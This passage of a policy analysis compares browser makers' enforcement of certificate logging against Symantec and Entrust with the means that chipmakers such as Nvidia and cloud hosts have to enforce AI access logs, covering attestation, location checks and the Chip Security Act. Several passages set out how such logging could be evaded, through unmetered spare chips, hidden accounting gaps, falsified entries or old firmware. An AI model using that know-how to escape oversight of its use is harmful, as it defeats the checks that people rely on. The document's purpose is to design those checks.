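Symantec had four months to argue its case on a public mailing list before Google decided, and Google also took comments from Mozilla and website owners. The final plan, reproduced by Markham (2017) in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, was gentler than the first. Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 instead of August 2017, and from October 2018 it would reject all certificates issued by Symantec's old systems, which gave website owners 19 months from the first proposal.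 Symantec could keep selling certificates if another CA ran the systems that issued them, but it sold the business to DigiCert instead.

Google had presented the plan through its process for changing web features, which requires approval from designated engineers. It ultimately skipped their approval and treated the plan as "a product-level decision". Symantec could therefore respond to the charges, but Google didn't have to take its response into account.

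Mozilla did little to restrain Google here. Markham, who was handling the matter for Mozilla, had wanted to reject the older certificates sooner, by December 2017. But Firefox would then have risked being the first browser to block the sites, and Markham told the mailing list that Mozilla would adopt Google's date by default.

### Expelling a small one

Entrust was a much easier target. In March 2019 it had about 98,000 unexpired certificates in the logs that Serrano and colleagues checked, roughly one in 1,400 of the total. Its share of web traffic was probably higher because it sold to large organisations. Google announced on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, and the rule took effect on 12 November.

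In its notice, Google cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. It did not accuse Entrust of issuing fake certificates to attackers. Wilkinson (2024) replied for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, writing that the company had misread the industry's rules and issued faulty certificates, then issued more while trying to fix the problem. Wilkinson described these errors as unrelated to security. Entrust had then given customers extra time to replace the certificates, although the rules required it to cancel them within five days. Wilkinson accepted that Entrust could have helped to prevent the trouble by keeping its earlier promises.

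The two root programs handled Entrust differently. Mozilla publicly asked for a detailed report on the incidents and on what had happened to the company's 2020 promises, then took public comments before deciding. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, found that the new promises did not differ meaningfully from those Entrust had already broken, and set a cut-off of 30 November. Google had announced its decision 34 days before Mozilla did. Its notice relied on the public incident reports, in which Entrust had been able to explain itself, and mentioned no separate hearing.

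Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in early 2025. Symantec and Entrust both lost their public certificate businesses within about a year of a browser maker's decision, but neither company had to close.

The logs had also made expulsion less disruptive. Chrome had to reject Symantec certificates that were already in use, but it rejected Entrust certificates only if their earliest receipt was dated after the cut-off, so existing ones worked until they expired. The logs date the receipts, so Entrust could not get round the rule by backdating certificates. CT, which began as a way to watch CAs, ended up giving browser makers a more precise way to punish them. An AI access log could have a similar effect, because an enforcer that can read the entries can single out one user or one kind of use with little harm to itself.

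### Changing the rules for everyone

Browser makers have also used their power to change the rules for every CA at once. A certificate that lasts for years stays dangerous for years if someone steals its key, and the facts it certifies may change before it expires. Shorter lifetimes reduce both risks but give website owners more work. *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024) describes how browser makers and CAs fought over certificate lifetimes in the CA/Browser Forum, which sets common rules for the industry.

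In 2017 the forum cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 825 days, with no votes against. In September 2019 Google proposed cutting it to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that voted supported the proposal, but only 35% of the CAs did, and it failed. Apple then announced that its products would reject longer-lasting certificates anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed. Apple gave about six months' notice, and its limit took effect in September 2020.

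The forum next held a big vote on certificate lifetimes in April 2025, when it approved an Apple proposal to reduce them in steps to 47 days by 2029. This time no CA voted against the reduction. Automatic renewal had by then made short lifetimes easier to manage, which must explain part of the change. But the CAs also knew from 2020 that voting a proposal down would not protect them from shorter lifetimes.

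### Which limits worked

The forum has limited browser makers less than its voting rules suggest. A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the voting CAs and a majority of the voting browser makers. Grindal and colleagues studied the forum's ballots and nearly a decade of its minutes, and interviewed ten of its most active members. The ballots they classified divide as follows.

| | CAs in favour | CAs opposed |
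|---|---|---|
| Browser makers in favour | 156 | 4 |
| Browser makers opposed | 11 | 15 |

Browser makers and CAs usually agreed, so the forum settles many questions by consent. When they disagreed, browser makers' opposition stopped a proposal almost three times as often as CAs' opposition did. Even that ratio overstates the CAs' influence, because the failed 2019 proposal came into force anyway.

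The forum also has no enforcement powers. DigiCert told its customers after the Entrust decision that the forum does not decide which CAs to trust, and that the companies that do are overwhelmingly large browser makers, "especially Google Chrome". One interviewee told Grindal and colleagues that the forum is a place where root programs coordinate policies and get feedback from CAs. That coordination may strengthen browser makers as much as it restrains them, because users cannot avoid a strict rule by switching browsers if all the browser makers adopt it together.

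Rival root programs protect users better than they protect CAs. They can reject certificates from Google's own CA even if Google does not. Apple also doesn't let Chrome use Google's list of CAs on iPhones, so Google's action against Entrust did not affect Chrome there. But a CA that Chrome rejects gets little help from being on Mozilla's list, because its customers need their websites to work in every major browser. Each additional root program can refuse a CA, but none can overrule another's refusal.

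Public incident reports have worked better, although they also depend on browser makers to act. They give outsiders a record to check accusations against, which makes it harder for a root program to expel a CA on a pretext. CAs have also become more open. Serrano and colleagues found that CAs reported 8% of the incidents themselves in 2017 and 31% in 2018. But in 2019 only Mozilla reviewed applications from new CAs in public, and Google remarked in 2017 that neither Apple nor Microsoft announced changes of trust in advance.

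The European Union has tried to limit browser makers by law. In 2024 it revised eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identity, to make browsers recognise "qualified" website certificates. These name the organisation behind a site and come from CAs that an EU member state supervises. Article 45 forbids mandatory requirements for these certificates beyond those in the regulation. A browser maker with well-founded concerns about a security breach may act against particular certificates, but it must explain why in writing to the European Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificates qualified, it can ask the browser maker to reverse its action.

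Hundreds of security researchers had signed an open letter against the plan in late 2023. They warned that a government could use a CA under its supervision to intercept people's web traffic, and that browsers would be unable to expel the CA or insist on safeguards such as CT. The danger is real, because Kazakhstan's government used the national telecoms company to make people install a certificate that let it spy on them. The EU argued that a few companies, mostly American, should not be able to shut out CAs that European authorities had approved. The preamble to the final text says browser makers stay free to secure connections as they think best. This seems to let them take the organisation's name from a qualified certificate while applying their own rules to the certificate that encrypts the connection. If so, the regulation gives European CAs a right to be displayed, but browser makers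 keep most of their veto.

An American court case came closer to separating Google's roles. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and the Justice Department asked for a forced sale of Chrome. The judge refused in September 2025. Google's power over CAs was not the reason for the proposed sale, but a sale would have removed a conflict of interest by separating the browser from Google's CA and its logs. The new owner could still have expelled any CA it liked.

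Users' freedom to switch browsers has most clearly limited this power. Google gave websites 19 months to stop using Symantec certificates because rejecting them suddenly would have made Chrome look faulty. But this limit applies only when many websites would break, so it protects large CAs much better than small ones. It also depends on people being able to install another browser in a few minutes, and customers of a chipmaker or cloud host cannot switch as easily.

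### Safety and accountability

Grindal and colleagues think the arrangement has served the public well. Browser makers want people to feel safe on the web, and they know far more about CAs than users do. CAs have weaker reasons to be strict, because they earn money by issuing certificates. Serrano and colleagues point out that even the auditors who inspect CAs risk losing a client if they write a damning report. Governments have the authority to regulate CAs, but some are also among the most likely attackers.

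A fall in certificate errors supports this view. Grindal and colleagues cite 2018 research that found errors in more than 12% of the certificates issued in 2012 but in only 0.02% of those from 2017. Over the same years, the number of incidents that Serrano and colleagues recorded rose from 5 to 135. The two findings are compatible because the rules became stricter and the logs made small mistakes much easier to find. CAs had little reason to reduce errors until someone could take away their business, but browser makers can't take all the credit for the fall. Much of the growth in certificates came from a few large CAs that issue them automatically and rarely get them wrong.

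The objection to this arrangement is that nobody outside the browser makers can review their decisions. Google says a CA must bring Chrome's users more value than risk, and Google decides whether it does. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla also reserve the right to remove a CA at their discretion. Grindal and colleagues argue that browser makers have nothing to gain from unfair exclusions because they don't take part in the CA market. But their paper names Google Trust Services as a CA, and it could gain customers when Google removes a rival.

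None of these studies reports that Google has used its root program to help its own CA. Mozilla, which has no CA business to protect, reached the same conclusion as Google about Symantec and Entrust. On this record, browser makers have mostly used their power well, and the web is probably safer for it. If one of them misused it against a small CA, though, the CA could complain in public and other root programs could go on trusting it, but its customers would still have to leave before their certificates ran out.

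## Could chipmakers refuse unlogged AI use?

Chipmakers can refuse to sell to a company that doesn't keep an access log, but they have no practical way yet to stop a particular person from using a model. The closest thing to a test has been a debate in Washington since May 2025 over a much more modest demand, that AI chips shipped abroad show roughly where they are. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, did not support the idea for most of that time. It changed its position in November 2026, after a scandal in which its chief executive briefly lost his job.

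### Who supplies the chips

Most advanced AI outside China runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of these GPUs, and AMD sells a competing line. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own AI chips, which gives some developers an alternative to Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, so a refusal by Nvidia would barely affect them. Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. OpenAI has relied more heavily on Nvidia, though it has ordered chips from AMD and is designing its own with Broadcom.

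There are fewer suppliers further up the supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the leading chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It needs machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds to print the finest circuits. A refusal by TSMC or ASML would be much harder for a developer to avoid than one by Nvidia. But neither company deals with the people who run AI models, and TSMC would have to stop making a whole line of chips to punish one unlogged use.

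China has its own AI chip suppliers, chiefly Huawei and Cambricon. In 2025 they were far behind American companies in quality and scale, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, although China reportedly planned to triple its production of AI chips in 2026. These suppliers limit how much an American chipmaker can demand, because foreign customers who distrust its chips can buy Chinese ones instead, even if they are worse.

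### What a chipmaker can withhold

Nvidia's most effective way to refuse is to withhold its chips. Demand exceeds supply, so Nvidia decides which customers grow. Neoclouds, companies that buy its GPUs and rent out computing capacity, have the least bargaining power. In late November 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia had begun to require each neocloud to list its customers, and how much capacity each one needed, before allocating any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

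Nvidia told data-centre operators to keep at least 51% of their business outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Nvidia did not publish the rule. Sales staff and regional offices passed it on by word of mouth, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A company that can set such a condition could also require its customers to keep access logs.

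How much a developer would lose depends on how fast it is growing and how many of its new chips come from Nvidia. Suppose a developer plans to double its computing power every year. Let s be the share of its new chips that Nvidia supplies, and t the number of years since Nvidia cut it off. If it can't replace the missing chips, the fraction of its planned computing power that it lacks is

s × (1 − 1/2^t)

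| Nvidia's share of new chips | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The growth rate and the shares are invented. If Nvidia stopped supplying it, a developer that buys only from Nvidia would fall badly behind its rivals within a year, so the threat could well persuade it to keep a log. But in every case in the table, the developer keeps the chips it already owns. A chief executive whose secret project needs a twentieth of those chips can run it for as long as they last. Nvidia also cannot carry out the threat until somebody discovers the unlogged use and reports it to the company.

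Nvidia keeps some control over its chips after the sale through software. Its recent data-centre chips run only firmware, the low-level software inside the chip, that carries Nvidia's signature. Some researchers have proposed chips that would run a model only after receiving a log receipt, and that check would probably go in the signed firmware. Nvidia already uses a check at the time of use to collect fees. Some of its software for dividing a GPU among several users requires the machine to get a licence from a licence server, and performance drops if it can't.

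Updates give chipmakers less control. A customer without them misses bug fixes and support for newer software, but the chip keeps working. A developer that expects the next firmware version to restrict it can also keep the old one installed.

Nvidia has tried to restrict what buyers do with a chip at least once. In 2021 it released graphics cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its speed, because miners were buying up cards intended for video games. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit from one model. By the following year miners had software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. An engineer using an AI model without guardrails would also be harder to detect than a miner, because Ethereum mining repeats one known calculation and the engineer's use produces no such pattern.

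### What a chip can observe

Modern AI chips can prove their identity and what firmware (low-level software) they run. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that should never leave it. To check a chip remotely, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip returns a signed statement containing that number and the fingerprints of its firmware, and the verifier compares the fingerprints with the approved ones. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. Nvidia markets this process, called attestation, to customers who want to process confidential data on other people's machines, and cloud companies use it to confirm that nobody has tampered with a job, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

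The same signature can help establish where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to go there and back. A chip smuggled from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. The smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

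Slow cables and indirect routes make the estimate less precise. The Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is usually accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish an AI company's official data centre from a secret one across town.

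Neither technique identifies the user. When someone sends a request to a model, the developer's software checks the account, decides which version of the model and which guardrails apply, and usually combines the request with several others before passing the resulting numbers to the chip. Those numbers don't include the user's name or privileges, which belong in an access log, and the chip performs the same kind of multiplication whoever sent the request.

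Attestation could still support a log indirectly. The chip might show that a machine is running an approved program, which would identify and record each user before answering. But someone outside the company would have to demand that proof and act when it was missing, and the chief executive could run the model on a machine that nobody checks.

### Measured against Chrome

On nearly all of the five conditions that let Chrome enforce certificate logging, a chipmaker's position is weaker.

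An enforcer needs to see each event that the log should record, but a chipmaker sees only orders for chips and, at best, some data about their condition and location. Even firmware that required a receipt for each use would have to rely on the developer's software to identify the user. A developer could therefore obtain a valid receipt for a false entry, such as one that attributed the chief executive's session to a junior engineer.

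The enforcer must also be able to refuse at the moment of use. Nvidia mostly refuses months earlier, when it allocates chips, or later, when it stops supplying a customer that has misbehaved. A receipt check also could not depend on a live connection, because some data centres keep their machines disconnected from outside networks.

Of these conditions, Nvidia comes closest to meeting independence from the log, since the log would mostly record other companies' conduct. But Nvidia has invested in developers it supplies, including OpenAI, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has disclosed possible purchasing commitments of up to $32 billion to neoclouds. Google's conflict of interest is more serious, because enforcing logging on its TPUs would mean checking the use of its own Gemini models. No rival chipmaker could check TPUs the way other browsers check Google's certificate authority.

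Developers also have several ways around a chipmaker's refusal. They can keep using chips they already own, design their own, rent someone else's, or buy second-hand or smuggled ones. Faisal, citing CNBC, reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips reached the resale market within two weeks of a new US rule that made it harder to rent them to Chinese companies. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. Nvidia would struggle to keep a few thousand chips from a rich American company when the US government, by that estimate, couldn't keep far more out of China.

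Chrome's last advantage was that it had little to lose by refusing. Nvidia's losses would depend on whom it refused. While demand exceeds supply, it can turn away a small neocloud and sell the same chips to another buyer. Refusing a whole class of customers could lose it far more revenue. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new American rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Refusing one of its largest customers could also prompt that customer to develop its own chips faster. Browser makers found Entrust much easier to expel than Symantec, and Nvidia would likewise find it easiest to discipline the companies that matter least, which do not include frontier developers.

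### The Chip Security Act

The dispute over the US Chip Security Act shows how chipmakers respond to a milder demand. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties, including Representative Bill Foster, backed a version in the House. The bill was meant to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China by requiring some way to verify that nobody had diverted American chips sent abroad.

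A basic check looks inexpensive, and researchers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer cites research from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggesting that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The trusted servers would cost about $25,000 a year each, and the institute thought 100 to 500 would be enough, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These estimates come from people who favour tracking, but they would have to be hundreds of times too low before cost became a serious obstacle for a company of Nvidia's size.

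Nvidia was also under pressure from China. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects building remote controls into GPUs. Nvidia argues that hackers or hostile states could seize such controls, and that the same chips run medical scanners and air traffic radar. It cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device with a government backdoor, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

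The security argument is a good one, and it applies to access logs. A chip that runs a model only with a receipt effectively has a kill switch, controlled by whoever issues the receipts. If the log fails or an attacker steals its keys, every chip that depends on it could stop. A designer could limit the check to large data centres and exempt medical scanners, but hospitals and emergency services increasingly depend on AI that runs in those data centres.

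The argument is weaker against tracking, because Nvidia accepts software features that the user knows about and controls, and a location check can be one of those. Transformer suggests a commercial reason for treating the two ideas alike: foreign customers who distrust American chips may stop buying them.

The bill's supporters took care to separate tracking chips from disabling them. Its text may not be read as requiring any mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) The Action Fund calls this clause a prohibition, but under the wording it quotes, the bill only doesn't require such mechanisms, so Nvidia could still add them and a later law could still require them. The Action Fund also reassures critics that tracking software would not reveal which models a chip runs or what data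 it processes. This limit protects customers' privacy but would also make the software nearly useless for an access log.

The industry's objections nonetheless continued. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version that month. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its text with the original:

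| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a basic mechanism | within 180 days | within one year |
| Reporting of diversion or tampering begins | within 180 days | within one year |
| Government finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years |
| Government then requires suitable ones | must | may, within two more years |

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, suspects that industry pressure explains the longer deadlines. Under the new timetable, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill becomes law. The committee's version also allows several alternatives to electronic checks, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that a company could move its chips before an expected inspection. The Commerce Department may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but does not have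 to.

Foster then cast doubt on the claim that tracking was infeasible. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, published on 12 November 2026, he said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster cosponsored the bill, so he isn't a neutral witness. But the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia's conduct over the next three weeks made his account easy to believe.

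On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring tool it had introduced the year before. Nvidia gave no starting date. The tool verifies the identity and location of GPUs and already covered more than 100,000 of them, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It infers location partly from signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Eight months before the announcement, Nvidia's trade association had called roughly the same requirement potentially infeasible.

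By then the bill was close to becoming law. Leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not yet voted on the defence act.

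Even if it became law, the Chip Security Act would do little for access logs, because it covers chips that leave the United States, and the most powerful American developers do much of their work inside the country. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 to require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. This would come closer to enforcing logging, because somebody could refuse access at the moment of use, but the licence would apply to the chip's operator and would not identify the person asking the model a question.

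### The scandal of November 2026

US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, of diverting some of them to China.

Jensen Huang admits the affair but says he didn't know of any such links and doesn't believe she is a Chinese agent. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing, and Beijing calls the spying allegations baseless, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. Shares in AI companies had been falling, and President Trump says he pushed for Huang's return.

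The Megaspeed case shows how long Nvidia took to refuse a suspicious customer. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, according to a government statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Huang told senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let its staff inspect some boxed servers during a visit. Both accounts can be true, but in both Nvidia acted only after it had delivered chips, and it did not get those chips back by refusing further sales.

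Earlier in 2025, on a trip to Taiwan, Huang had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening, and blamed the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies, so Nvidia may not know where a chip ends up. But a New York Times investigation found that Nvidia had repeatedly overlooked signs of diversion, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). In either case, Nvidia lost track of entire servers, and access logging would require it to keep track of individual sessions.

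Nvidia's incentives were also a problem because, unlike Chrome, it earned money from the companies it would have had to refuse, wherever the chips went. Its new head of compliance will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). This arrangement is ordinary, but it leaves the decision to refuse a valuable customer with the people who most want the sale.

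Nvidia is also poorly placed to refuse a head of state, one of the people an access log is meant to check. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, owes his return partly to President Trump, and its sales abroad depend on Trump's export policy. Huang also confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, a couple of months before the administration allowed sales of its H200 chips to China. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and none of this proves there was a bargain. Nvidia's leaders would still need unusual courage to cut off computing that the president wanted to use in secret.

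The government responded by regulating how chips are used after they are sold. Under an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after it has received the chips. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because officials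 think smugglers are more likely to use those countries.

Suppliers reacted by refusing more sales than the rule required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that some distributors told neoclouds they would sell them no Nvidia chips if any capacity went to Chinese companies. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, according to the Financial Times. Chipmakers and their distributors can evidently cut off customers within days when a government threatens to punish them for selling. They are much worse at finding out what customers do with the chips, and the new rule instead requires overseas data centres that serve companies from the restricted countries to identify their end users.

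## Could cloud hosts refuse it?

A cloud host keeps the machines it rents out in its own buildings, so it can switch them off, which a chipmaker cannot do. Amazon once shut down a customer with little more than a day's notice. Hosts have trouble knowing when to refuse, though, because they can see how much computing a customer uses but not which of its staff are using a model, or with what privileges. Some leading developers also run their models in their own companies' data centres, where no outside host could refuse them.

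### The argument for using hosts

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that hosts should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Banks already do something similar when they check who their customers are, keep records and block illegal payments. The paper gives hosts four roles:

- Securer. The host protects models and data from thieves, with guards and locks as well as network defences.
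- Record keeper. It keeps records of who rented computing and how much they used, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- Verifier. It checks that what a customer is doing matches what the customer has told the regulator.
- Enforcer. It restricts or cuts off customers that break the rules.

Hosts suit these roles because there are few of them and each large one usually serves several AI companies. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips, so a host could watch only the few customers that rent on that scale. It could also penalize a customer in steps, by stopping one job, reducing the customer's computing or charging a fine before closing the account.

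In one of the paper's examples, a host could refuse to supply the computers for a very large training run until the developer proved it had notified the government. An access-logging rule could work the same way, with the host asking for evidence of logging before it starts the machines.

Heim and colleagues also assess what hosts can do with present technology.

| Task | Feasible for a host? |
|---|---|
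| Establish who the customer is | Probably, with a thorough enough check |
| Tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one at scale | Probably |
| Measure how much computing a large job used | Yes |
| Check which code or data a job used | Not without looking at the customer's code or data |
| Cut off a customer's account | Yes, and hosts already do it |
| Block one particular model | Not without looking at the customer's code or data |

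A cloud host can't see most of what an access log records. Its customer is the company, but the log needs the name and privileges of a person inside that company. A secret session would also use very little computing power compared with the company's ordinary work. Anthropic rents the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Someone running an unguarded model on 100 of those chips would use less than 0.05% of them, and to the host the work would look like everything else the customer runs.

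Hosts see more when they serve a model themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models reached the last of the three in October 2026. The developer may have no operational control over the computers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Each request goes through the host's systems, so the host could demand a receipt for every use, much as Chrome does for every certificate. That would cover a government agency that buys a model through Amazon, but not an engineer at the developer who tries out an unreleased model on machines the developer rents.

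### Finding the missing entries

A host could still help show that an access log is complete, which no log can show by itself. The host measures computing use for billing, and the developer cannot alter those measurements. If each log entry also recorded the chip time used, an auditor could compare the total with the bill.

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for a week. The meter shows 16.8 million chip-hours, but the log accounts for only 16.3 million. The developer would have to explain the missing 500,000 chip-hours, which is enough to keep almost 3,000 chips busy all week.

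This comparison depends on accurate accounting. If idle time and ordinary errors usually leave 1% of the chip-hours unexplained, a developer renting 100,000 chips could use 1,000 of them for a secret project without standing out. A dishonest developer could also hide the gap by inflating other people's entries. The developer would have to log training and experiments as well as conversations with models, since they all appear on the same bill. Even so, the meter makes large omissions risky, and the host can run this check without reading anybody's data.

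Confidential computing might let a host check more. The hardware hides a job's code and data from the host but can still attest to which program is running. Heim and colleagues think further research could let customers use it to prove detailed facts about their work without revealing the rest. A host could then refuse to start a machine unless the hardware attested that it was running a program that logs each user before answering. The host could also shut the machine down later if the receipts stopped arriving.

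The scheme would suit machines that serve a finished product, because their software changes slowly enough for someone to approve each version. But researchers rewrite their programs many times a day. A host that insisted on approving every version would halt their research, while exempting research machines would give the chief executive an obvious place to work without being logged.

### What the law asks of hosts

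When Heim and colleagues wrote, the US government was starting to give hosts some of these duties under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out parts of the revoked order. The rule would have required American hosts to identify their foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs by foreigners, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The revocation did not by itself end the proposal because the rule also rests on a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains.

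A draft bill in the U.S. Congress, dated 11 January 2026, would make American cloud hosts verify their foreign customers' identities to find out whether particular foreign organisations are training AI in American data centres. The firmest duty in force comes from the November 2026 export rule, which makes some overseas data centres identify their end users.

All these measures concern foreigners, so they don't cover an American developer that rents from an American host, or its chief executive. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the duties to domestic customers that use frontier-scale computing. The government would then know which companies were training the largest models, but not who inside those companies was using them.

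### Who hosts whom

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. If all the big American hosts refused a developer, it would therefore struggle to find enough computing power elsewhere.

The same few cloud hosts also develop AI or own parts of companies that do. Chrome mostly checks certificates from other companies, and this separation from the companies it checks is harder for hosts to match than any of its other advantages. The table shows where the main American developers got their computing power in late 2026.

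| Developer | Rents from | Own or parent company's data centres |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave; TensorWave has agreed to supply more | Almost none at the end of 2025 |
| Anthropic | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX | Has begun leasing dedicated ones |
| Google DeepMind | No major outside host | Google's |
| Meta | Outside hosts, for part of its needs | Mostly its own |
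| xAI | No major outside host | SpaceX's |

At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, a refusal would have to come from inside the same company. Heim and colleagues anticipated this and say that a company should not escape the rules by labelling its computing as internal. A law could give Google's data-centre staff the same duties as an outside host. But those staff answer to the same chief executive as the people building Gemini, and an access log is partly meant to check that chief executive.

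OpenAI and Anthropic use outside hosts, but most of the large ones have other interests in the two companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, citing Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once the company's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, although each investor can waive its own cap. Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI.

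These ties could distort a host's judgement in either direction. Google might overlook missing receipts because, as an investor in Anthropic, it would lose money by cutting the company off. But it also makes Gemini and would gain from a rival's trouble, so it might be too eager to find receipts missing. Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that its hosts could put their own computing needs first and learn things about its business that help them compete, and they would learn more if they collected log receipts.

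SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows how vague a host's conditions can be. SpaceX owns Anthropic's competitor xAI and rents computing in Memphis to Anthropic. When the deal became public in May 2026, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the computing if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the condition was missing from the press release. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, observed that Musk would presumably decide for himself what counted as harm. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk later said SpaceX might need the machines back if computing became very scarce. A host with both reasons available could cite harm when it wanted the computing for itself.

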